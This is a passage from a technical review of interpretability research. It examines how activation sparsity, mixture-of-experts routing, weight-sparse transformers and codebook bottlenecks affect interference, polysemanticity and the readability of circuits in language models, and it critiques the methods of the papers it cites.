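Even so, the drop in T5-Base is big enough to matter for interference. Its MLP layers have 3,072 neurons and write to a stream of 768 dimensions. With random output directions and equal strengths, the earlier formula √(K/d) gives an error of 1.41 when half the neurons are active and 0.33 when 83 are. These figures are rough because training changes both the directions and the strengths. The error in this formula depends on the number of active neurons rather than the percentage. When Li and colleagues widened the MLP layers and kept the rest of the model fixed, the percentage fell but the number rose, so by this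 formula the wider model would have more interference.

Li and colleagues also imposed sparsity directly with TopK. T5 models with K set to 64 nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary T5 models. An image model with K = 128 matched the ordinary model on clean pictures and was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on noisy ones. Lower interference could explain the gain on noisy pictures, but so could other effects of constraining a model.

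### Sparsity in newer models

Most newer models use GELU or SiLU, whose outputs are almost never exactly zero. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, argued that this sacrifices a lot of speed for little gain in accuracy. They replaced the activation function in already trained models with ReLU and trained them on another 30 billion tokens. In Falcon 7B, the share of zeros rose from 1 to 94 per cent, and the average accuracy on nine tests fell from 66.8 to 65.2 per cent.

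The large change in L0 probably had little effect on interference. The inputs to the neurons had almost the same distribution before and after the extra training, and GELU maps negative inputs to values between about −0.17 and 0, so most of the activations that became zero must already have been small. As in the earlier calculation with random directions, zeroing weak activations barely changes the typical error.

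Some recent models get sparsity from squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that the share of activations that were zero in a small model of this kind rose from about 50 to 82 per cent during training, and that the share in the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H is 92.7 per cent.

Many other models have gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two values read from the residual stream, one of which passes through SiLU and acts as the gate. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) trains models to select neurons by their gates. After training on 10 billion tokens, Qwen-3.5-4B stayed within 1.0 percentage point of the dense model at 75 per cent sparsity and within 1.9 points at 85 per cent.

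Without retraining, sparsity can reduce accuracy much more. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, first tried switching off the neurons with the smallest activations. The older, ReLU-based OPT-6.7B lost less than 5 per cent of its accuracy with over 60 per cent of neurons off, but Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 20 per cent off. They then ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the output. This estimate multiplies the activation by the gradient and adds a correction for how neurons in different layers affect one another. The method worked better, and they claim up to 70 per cent sparsity with less than 5 per cent loss of accuracy.

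The claim seems to refer to points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a generated text matches a reference. On TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, Gemma-2B fell from 10.7 to 5.3 at 70 per cent sparsity, and Llama-3-8B fell from 26.5 to 21.7 at 60 per cent. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about sparsity without retraining, finding that pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models all tolerate some sparsity. It uses a top-p rule, which usually means keeping the largest activations until they make up a chosen share of the total.

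| Model | Source of sparsity | Share at zero or switched off | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU, ordinary training | 97.3% | No separate cost |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU, ordinary training | 92.7% | No separate cost |
| Falcon 7B | Change to ReLU, further training | 94% | Accuracy 66.8 → 65.2 |
| Llama 7B | Change to ReLU, further training | 62% | Accuracy 68.4 → 67.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Selection by gate, further training | 85% | Within 1.9 points of dense |
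| Llama-3-8B | Estimated effect, no retraining | 60% | BLEU 26.5 → 21.7 |

These results measure accuracy, computation and memory, not monosemanticity or interference. The poor results for Llama-3-8B suggest that its weak activations matter collectively. That would be consistent with features being spread across many neurons, but we can't infer what the weak activations represent from a drop in accuracy.

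### Small neuron circuits in ordinary models

A model whose activations are almost never zero can still depend on few neurons for a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model with gated neurons. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". To find the circuit, they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that preference and set neurons outside the circuit to their average activation over the dataset instead of to zero.

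About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of SAE units were about the same size. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of its neurons, which partly explains why they favoured SAEs. That output has no privileged basis, and circuits built from its coordinates were about 100 times larger.

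The averaging makes the task easier than it sounds. All the sentences follow a few templates, so the average activations still encode what the sentences share, such as that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons encode the difference between singular and plural, and the rest of the model can still compute most of what else the task requires.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions from 257 that had a strong effect, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

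These neurons clearly matter, but they may well have other meanings. One neuron in the Dallas group had a description mainly about Houston, and one that helped produce "Austin" had the description "words ending in 'un'", so a small circuit doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that small circuits require SAEs than against the claim that ordinary models have interference.

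### How routing separates features

Mixture-of-experts models impose sparsity on whole groups of neurons. They replace the single MLP layer with N smaller ones, called experts, and add a router that scores the experts for each token. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero unless the router selected that expert. The layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP layer in which entire blocks of neurons are zero. Ordinary models select whole experts, but some designs meant for interpretability use a hierarchy of routers to select single code units.

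If the router sends French text to one expert and Python code to another, French and Python features don't compete for the same neurons. Gao and colleagues class this as explicit modularization, and note that routing can complicate training and limit what a model can express. Some competition also remains, because features within an expert still share its neurons and all the experts read from and write to the same residual stream.

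### Routing in a toy network

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea by adding experts to Elhage and colleagues' toy network. Each expert uses its own matrix and biases to compress the input features and restore them. The input has 100 equally important features, and each model has 20 hidden units in total. The parameter counts below are calculated from the set-up described in the paper.

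| Model | Experts used per input | Hidden units used per input | Parameters, including biases and router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 units | – | 20 | 2,100 |
| 4 experts of 5 units | 1 | 5 | 2,800 |
| 10 experts of 2 units | 2 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 20 experts of 1 unit | 5 | 5 | 6,000 |

Chaudhari and colleagues say the models have the same total number of parameters, though the counts match only for the compression matrices. The expert models, however, use at most a quarter as many hidden units on any one input.

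To measure superposition, they use the length of each feature's direction, which shows whether an expert represents the feature, and the sum of its squared overlaps with the expert's other features. They call a feature "monosemantic" if this sum is low. That only means its direction is nearly at right angles to the others, so the feature may still be spread over several neurons. The main summary is the number of features per dimension:

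(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Here m is the number of hidden units in an expert, ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of its feature directions, and pₑ is how much the model uses the expert. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

The dense model had the most features per dimension. This ratio fell as the number of experts rose, and the expert models tended to stay near one feature per dimension. But the dense model also had lower loss than the expert models at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed with more experts but never closed, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that routing may improve interpretability without sacrificing performance.

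The model with four experts shows where the extra loss could come from. Suppose it uses each expert on a quarter of inputs, and each expert stores ten features of length 1 as five pairs of opposite directions, for 40 features in total. Then for each expert ‖Wᵉ‖² is 10, m is 5, and the score is 2. A dense model that stores 40 features as 20 opposite pairs also has a score of 2. In both models, every feature overlaps with exactly one other.

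If two of the 40 features are active at random, each at strength 1, the dense model restores both perfectly unless they are opposites, which happens 1 time in 39 (2.6 per cent). In the expert model, the two features belong to different experts 30 times in 39 (77 per cent), and the model then loses one of them because the router can select only one expert. Routing prevents features in different experts from distorting one another, but in this model it does so by leaving some of them out, an error that the overlap measures don't include.

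This would be less of a problem in a real language model, because a feature that none of the selected experts reads stays in the residual stream for later layers, whereas in the toy network the experts are the only path to the output. The toy network also has an unrealistic advantage, since its router receives the original 100 features before any compression, while a language model's router has to read features from a stream that may already contain interference.

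Chaudhari and colleagues show that having a separate expert for every combination of features would avoid the omissions if the number of active features never exceeded the number of hidden units in each expert. With 100 features and five hidden units per expert, this would take about 75 million experts.

The comparison among the three expert models is less certain than their comparison with the dense model. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability of using an expert and as the expert's average weight in the output. These are the same when k = 1. But if each of the 20 experts in the last model stores one feature of length 1, using the probability gives a score of 1, while using the average weight gives 0.2. Since k rises from 1 to 2 to 5 along with the number of experts, part of the reported decline could come from the formula.

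In another experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with ten experts of ten units, using standard random initialisation. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no feature free of superposition, and 387 had exactly one. When that one feature was the only active one, the router used the expert 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent overall. The experts specialise, but most of the features they store still overlap.

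### Chess models with sparse experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that ordinary experts have dense activations. Their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU neurons in its experts and selects the experts likely to have the fewest active ones. Running every expert to count its active neurons would lose the computation saved by using only a few experts, so the router uses each expert's weights to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its neuron inputs. If those inputs are roughly normally distributed, about 16 per cent of the neurons are active when μ = −σ and 7 per cent when μ = −1.5σ.

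Researchers compared several designs by training small models on written records of chess games. Chess is useful because they know the true state of the board. The coverage score measures how well the best neuron for each of many board properties detects that property, averaged over all the properties. A second score measures how well the board can be reconstructed from the neurons. Higher is better for both.

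| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary experts did better than the dense models even though they had almost no internal sparsity. When the experts in MoE-X used GELU instead of ReLU, about 4,091 of the 4,096 available neurons were active, compared with 166 with ReLU. ReLU experts with an ordinary router scored 0.418 for coverage and 0.829 for reconstruction. Silencing most of the neurons therefore helped with reconstructing the board, but it didn't produce better detectors for individual properties.

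Width may explain much of the experts' advantage. The eight experts have 16,384 neurons in total, compared with 4,096 in the dense models, so there are more candidates for the best detector of each property. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues found that widening a dense layer to 8,192 neurons raised coverage to 0.53. This is higher than for any model in the table, although the settings may not be comparable.

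Monet uses a very large number of small experts, each meant to carry one meaning. In Yang and colleagues' test, it scored below the dense GELU model, which they attribute to a routing scheme that makes the experts depend on one another. But they were testing a rival to their own design, they tested it only on chess, and they scored neurons, although Monet's intended unit of meaning is the expert.

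Yang and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. On one collection of web pages, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 Small and 18.4 for a model with ordinary experts. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss, so lower is better. The comparison with GPT-2 somewhat favors MoE-X, which used 180 million parameters per token to GPT-2's 124 million. In a detection test, descriptions of the smaller MoE-X's neurons did about as well as descriptions of SAE units for GPT-2, and descriptions of a larger MoE-X's neurons did better. The test sampled passages evenly from ten levels of activation, so a description couldn't score well by matching only a neuron's strongest examples.

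### Are ordinary experts less polysemantic?

Large models with ordinary experts matter more because they are already widely used. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared experts with dense layers across 12 language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX code, from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. If a classifier does as well with one neuron as with 64, that neuron is probably dedicated to the concept.

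Single neurons in experts often had near-perfect scores, while those in dense models scored much lower. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B. Models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token also tended to score higher. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent.

However, the method favours experts in two ways. First, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that its router sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. Second, the samples contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples before this selection, but not necessarily afterwards, and a surplus of positives can raise the F1 score they used. This score combines the share of positives that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that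 are correct. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive scores about 0.95 without using the neuron.

The researchers also reported only the best layer for each concept and, for expert models, only the best expert. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, and OLMo-7B has 32 layers. Finding one excellent detector among so many candidates is weak evidence about the typical neuron.

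Herbst and colleagues had more convincing results for whole experts. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts, and most of the descriptions predicted where an expert was active with an F1 score above 0.8. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX. They then wrote new prompts from the descriptions of 30 experts. In most cases, the described expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router selected it 20 per cent of the time. They don't claim that experts are fully monosemantic, and an expert can have a clear overall function and still contain polysemantic neurons.

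They also acknowledge that superposition may exist between experts, which the layer sizes make very likely. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the sparsest routing in the study, selects eight of the 128 experts in each expert layer per token. Each expert has 768 neurons, so up to 6,144 neurons can be active at once, all writing to a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. That is three times as many neurons as the stream has orthogonal directions.

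## Transformers with sparse weights

In an expert layer, every active neuron can still write to the whole residual stream. If most of a model's weights are removed, the same ones for every input, each neuron connects to only a few of the stream's entries, and its connections are few enough to list. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code with as few as one weight in a thousand non-zero. Their circuits are among the easiest to read in any language model, but the models also have sparse activations, so the sparse weights may not be the only reason.

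### Keeping only the largest weights

After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. It does the same for token embeddings and biases. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it larger than one of the surviving weights. Training starts with dense weights and gradually reduces the number of non-zero ones, usually over the first half of the run.

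Limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages the model from spreading a concept over many entries of the residual stream, called channels. Suppose five neurons need to read a feature. They need five nonzero weights in total if the feature has its own channel, but 100 if it is spread evenly over 20 channels and they read all of it. A dense model has the extra weights available anyway, but in a sparse model they count toward the limit. The constraint therefore gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it normally lacks.

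Gao and colleagues also replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean. Zeros then stay zero, which LayerNorm doesn't guarantee.

Sparse connections don't reduce overlap by themselves. Suppose each neuron writes to four random channels out of 2,048, with weights of equal size and random sign. Two neurons share a channel less than 1 per cent of the time, so nearly all pairs have zero overlap. But pairs that share one usually have an overlap of 0.25 or −0.25, and the average squared overlap is 1/2,048, the same as for random dense directions. With 64 other neurons active at strength 1, the reading of a given neuron's direction is exact about 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is usually off by 0.25. The typical error is still √(K/d), where K is the number of other active neurons and d is the number of channels, as it is for dense directions.

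Training can improve on random connections by making neurons share channels only if they rarely fire together. The designer can also widen the model without adding non-zero weights, which spreads the same number of connections over more channels.

### Circuits for 20 Python tasks

To test whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string and choose the matching operation.

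For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The model's nodes are units such as single neurons, attention channels, and the channels that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The algorithm learned which nodes to delete by balancing the task loss against the number of nodes left, and it fixed each deleted node at its average activation over the training text. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

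Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the model had no good substitute for it. Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed reduced both.

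Circuit size is measured mainly by the number of edges, so some reduction is almost automatic when weights are sparse. If 100 neurons each read the same 100 channels in a dense model, there are 10,000 edges between them. If only one weight in a hundred is nonzero, there are about 100 edges, so the circuit is about 100 times smaller with the same number of nodes.

Edge counts can fall while interference stays nearly the same. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix from a trained dense model as the product of two sparse matrices. The coordinates between the two matrices become the units of the circuit. For one matrix in GPT-2 Small, these circuits needed fewer edges than circuits from exact factorisations of the same matrix into dense factors, because the sparse description has fewer connections. But the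 product computes nearly the same function as the original matrix, so the model's activations, and any interference between them, should barely change.

This objection doesn't fully explain the result for models trained with sparse weights. Drori (2026) replicated the experiment on simple English stories in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

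### How the model closes a string

The clearest circuit selects the closing quotation mark. It uses attention, in which every token has a query, a key and a value. An attention head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query.

The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron fires on either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.
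2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as the key and the second's as the value. The current token always has the same positive query, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type. This raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and solves the task almost perfectly. Only 41 edges, including those nine, connect its four main components (two neurons, a key channel and a value channel) to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues therefore think that someone could have understood the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

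The researchers also checked one of the circuit's output channels on ordinary training text. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. One could call this a single signed feature, or two opposite features that don't interfere as long as they never occur together. The researchers chose this channel because it was unusually clean, and not every node in the circuit was monosemantic.

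A second circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested ones. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. But the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so two brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. From this mechanism, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make it close a flat list twice. The long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way.

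This circuit is much more entangled with the rest of the model. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the researchers left out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. To do so, they had to rescale two of the remaining signals. They warn that this can hide superposition, although here the omitted parts seemed merely redundant. The researchers also chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

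By one measure, the sparsest model isn't the most readable. Gao and colleagues tested whether circuits still work when each node's activation is replaced with one of two values, low or high. If a circuit does, an explanation of it only needs to cover when each node is on, not how strongly. The results were noisy, but the replacement generally worked better in models with more non-zero weights, the opposite of the trend for circuit size.

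### Can the pruned circuits be trusted?

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. Drori found several reasons to doubt that it does. The most striking is a nonsense task in which the correct next word is "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, although the model had presumably never learned this rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes, so pruning does favour real behaviour, but evidently it can also produce a circuit for an arbitrary task.

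Pruning also changed the role of some remaining nodes. One was positive on men's names in the full model and negative on women's names in the pruned one. In another circuit, a head that normally attended to the name attended equally to every token after pruning.

Drori then tested generalisation with sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the gender of the first name or from the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when the genders match. In that case, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability close to zero.

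The final normalisation step causes part of the problem. Deleting most of the model weakens the signal, and normalisation enlarges it again, much as LayerNorm did with SoLU. When Drori kept the normalisation scale from the full model, the circuits became much larger, and generalisation improved in one model but got worse in another.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average activations, so their circuits may be more faithful. When Drori used averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues' predictions about long lists also held in the unpruned model, which is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a low loss in a pruned one. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fail stricter tests, in which deleted nodes take random values from other inputs. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm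 is flawed but makes no claim against sparse weights.

### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid this kind of pruning by studying single weights over general text. They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short Python function meant to identify those places, for example by checking whether the current token is *import* or *from*.

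To test a weight's function, the researchers keep the weight only where the function applies and remove it everywhere else. This should recover at least 75 per cent of the performance lost when the weight is removed entirely. Keeping the weight only where the function doesn't apply should recover at most 25 per cent. The function may cover no more than half of all positions, since a function that covered every position would otherwise pass automatically. The last column below counts only weights whose functions reliably passed on ten further samples of text.

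| Model | Zero weights | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python model of Gao and colleagues | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | none | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | none | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two Drori models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Some of the difference probably arises because a sparse model uses far fewer weights, so removing one harms performance more and gives a clearer signal. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large.

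The percentages also refer only to non-zero weights. Drori's dense model has about 50 times as many of these, so even at 1.5 per cent it probably has more interpretable weights in total. They are harder to use, though, because nearly all the weights around them have no clear description.

Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights failed the test. Some of these weights may still have a clear role that a short function of nearby tokens can't express. A function that passes describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

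### More neurons for the same number of weights

Gao and colleagues improved both loss and circuit size by widening the model without adding non-zero weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) test directly whether this kind of widening reduces interference. They start with a small network and split each neuron into several, dividing its input connections among them without overlap. They then remove a few of the smallest weights to compensate for the extra output connections and continue training.

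In the simplest experiment, the network has to detect whether at least one of eight clauses is true. Each clause has four inputs of its own and is true only if all four are on. The original network has eight neurons, and the wider ones have 16. The two middle columns below are averages calculated from the set-up, assuming that each connection, or each whole clause, goes to either half of a neuron at random.

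| Network | Neurons that can read all of a given clause | Neurons that can read all of two given clauses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 neurons | 8 | 8 | 78.7% |
| 16 neurons, random split | 1 | 0.06 | 88.7% |
| 16 neurons, split by clause | 8 | 4 | 99.4% |

Kong and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to fewer collisions. A collision is a neuron that can read every input of two clauses. Randomly splitting each neuron into α neurons divides the expected number of collisions by α^(2k−1), where *k* is the number of inputs per clause. For example, splitting each neuron in two when clauses have four inputs divides the expected number by 128.

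However, fewer collisions can't explain the whole ranking. Splitting by clause leaves far more possible collisions than random splitting but gives much better accuracy, probably because it never separates the inputs of a clause. A random split leaves only about one neuron that can detect a given clause on its own. Reducing interference therefore helps only if the connections that a feature needs stay together.

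The researchers also measured interference through feature capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector of weights for feature *i*, and the sum includes *i* itself. Capacity is 1 if a feature overlaps with no other, and falls as the overlaps grow. Total capacity rose after splitting, and larger increases came with larger gains in accuracy. A second measure, the average cosine between neurons' weight vectors, fell in all but one setting. This is weaker evidence because splitting automatically lowers the cosine. When neurons are randomly split in two, those from different parents share only about a quarter of the inputs, and their cosine is about half that of their parents before any further training.

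Splitting also improved accuracy on several image-recognition tasks. The gains were largest in the networks with the fewest neurons, as expected if features were competing for neurons. In one case, a split network matched a dense one with 1.2 times as many non-zero weights. Grouping related inputs did no better than random splitting on these tasks, perhaps because the grouping method didn't find the real features. Networks with the same number of neurons and weights as the split ones, but without the rule against shared inputs, generally did worse, so the extra neurons alone don't account for the gain.

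This is the best evidence here that sparse weights can reduce interference as well as the number of edges. But the experiments use small classifiers, and Kong and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

### The part played by sparse activations

Gao and colleagues' transformers combine sparse weights with AbsTopK at every node location, generally keeping a quarter of the values, so their results don't isolate the effect of sparse weights. They apply AbsTopK to the layers' inputs, intermediate values and outputs, but not to the residual stream itself.

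The researchers varied the share of active units while keeping the total number of weights and the number of non-zero weights fixed. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between pretraining loss and circuit size, but too much worsened it. Sparser weights also allowed more units to be active before features merged into polysemantic ones. Weight sparsity and activation sparsity therefore seem to partly substitute for each other.

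Sparse weights also make the residual stream sparser, though no rule requires it. Its entries are rarely exactly zero, so L0 can't measure this sparsity, and Gao and colleagues use kurtosis instead. For values with an average of zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. It is 1 if every entry is 1 or −1, and 100 if 99 per cent of the entries are zero and the rest are 1 or −1. Kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser, which makes sense if each channel receives input from only a few neurons.

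It is hard to tell from these results how much sparse weights and sparse activations each contributed to the smaller circuits. Sparse weights can change the overlaps between features by confining neurons to different channels, but they also change which features are active and how strongly. AbsTopK changes the activations directly, and the weights then adapt to it during training. Comparing models with dense and sparse weights, each with and without AbsTopK and all at the same pretraining loss, would separate the effects of the two design choices. However, the model with sparse weights and no AbsTopK would probably still have sparser activations than the fully dense one.

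As a baseline for their own method, Yan and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 Small with sparse weights and no activation sparsity. On two of four tasks, its circuits failed the deletion test, because removing them barely reduced performance or even improved it. Sparse weights may not be enough without sparse activations, or this model's weights may not have been sparse enough, since only about 68 per cent of them were zero, a far smaller share than in Gao and colleagues' models. Korznikov and colleagues later ran the opposite experiment, varying activation sparsity at a fixed width.

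### Compute costs and existing models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is mainly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. On an H100, a widely used chip, the units built for this work can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also computes updates for all the weights, including those it then sets to zero. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones, which is one reason to look for designs based on sparse activations that need less computation.

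The models are also small. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Since sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, using linear maps called bridges to translate between the two at every layer. Each translation into the sparse model ends with AbsTopK, so a bridge is effectively a sparse autoencoder whose code is the sparse model's residual stream.

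In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single closing quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are early evidence that the two models represent some of the same things, but they cover only two hand-picked channels in four-layer models.

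The factorisation of Yan and colleagues takes much less training to get sparse connections from an existing model. After replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and adjusting the remaining weights, they reached a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for their model trained with sparse weights. They used 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion, not counting GPT-2's original training. They acknowledge that the resulting units are still not all independent or monosemantic. There is also no reason to expect the method to remove interference from the model it describes.

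## Sparse bottlenecks inside the model

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have readable circuits but need 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation. A sparse bottleneck leaves the weights dense and restricts a layer's input instead. It converts the input into a sparse code, rebuilds a vector from the few active units, and passes only that vector to the layer.

A layer behind a sparse bottleneck reads only the reconstruction, both during and after training, whereas the layer after an ordinary SAE reads the original activations. The model therefore has to learn to fit everything the layer behind the bottleneck needs into the code. Korznikov and colleagues object that SAE units may be artifacts of the method. A bottleneck avoids this problem for the layer behind it, because that layer has no other source of information. Korznikov and colleagues instead avoid it by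 applying TopK to the neurons themselves.

### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built an early version. Their bottleneck contains a codebook, a long list of learned vectors called codes. The model computes the cosine similarity between an activation vector a and every code, picks the set S of the k most similar codes, and replaces a with their sum:

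a_new = Σ cᵢ, for i in S

Each code is either on or off, so it can't carry extra features in weak activations, as a SoLU neuron could. But this also means it can't show how strongly a feature is present.

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to pretrained transformers where an attention head or MLP layer writes to the residual stream, then continued training. The loss was the usual cross-entropy plus the squared distance between each vector and its replacement. In preliminary runs, they trained only the codebooks and kept the rest of the model fixed. Performance was significantly worse, so the model evidently has to adapt to the bottleneck.

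To compare codes with known features, the experiment used text generated by a machine with 100 numbered states, each with ten equally likely successors. A four-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional stream received the state numbers one digit at a time and predicted the next digit. The last column shows how often the model moved to a valid next state when it generated its own sequences.

| Codebooks on | Active codes k | Loss | Valid moves |
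|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the model in the third row. In its last three MLP layers, they found some codes that fired on a particular state and others that fired on one of the 686 combinations of a state and a digit after it. The codes for states had an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best neuron at the same recall. When they swapped the MLP codes for those of another state, the model's predictions moved almost entirely to that state's successors.

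This is a better result than Bricken and colleagues got from one-hot neurons, which were still not cleanly interpretable. The number of available units probably explains the difference. Each codebook had 10,000 codes for fewer than 800 contexts, so no two contexts had to share a code.

The comparison with neurons is less convincing. Tamkin and colleagues count 128 neurons in each MLP layer, the same as the width of the residual stream. They may therefore have used the coordinates of the layer's output, which have no privileged basis. The model with these clean codes also performed worst in the table, with more than a third of its moves invalid.

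Allowing only one code at a time prevents interference within a codebook, but codes from different codebooks are still added together in the residual stream. With four attention heads and one MLP in each of four layers, the stream ends up with the sum of 20 codes in 128 dimensions. If their contributions had equal lengths and random directions, the earlier formula √(K/d) would give a typical error of 0.40.

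### Codebooks in language models

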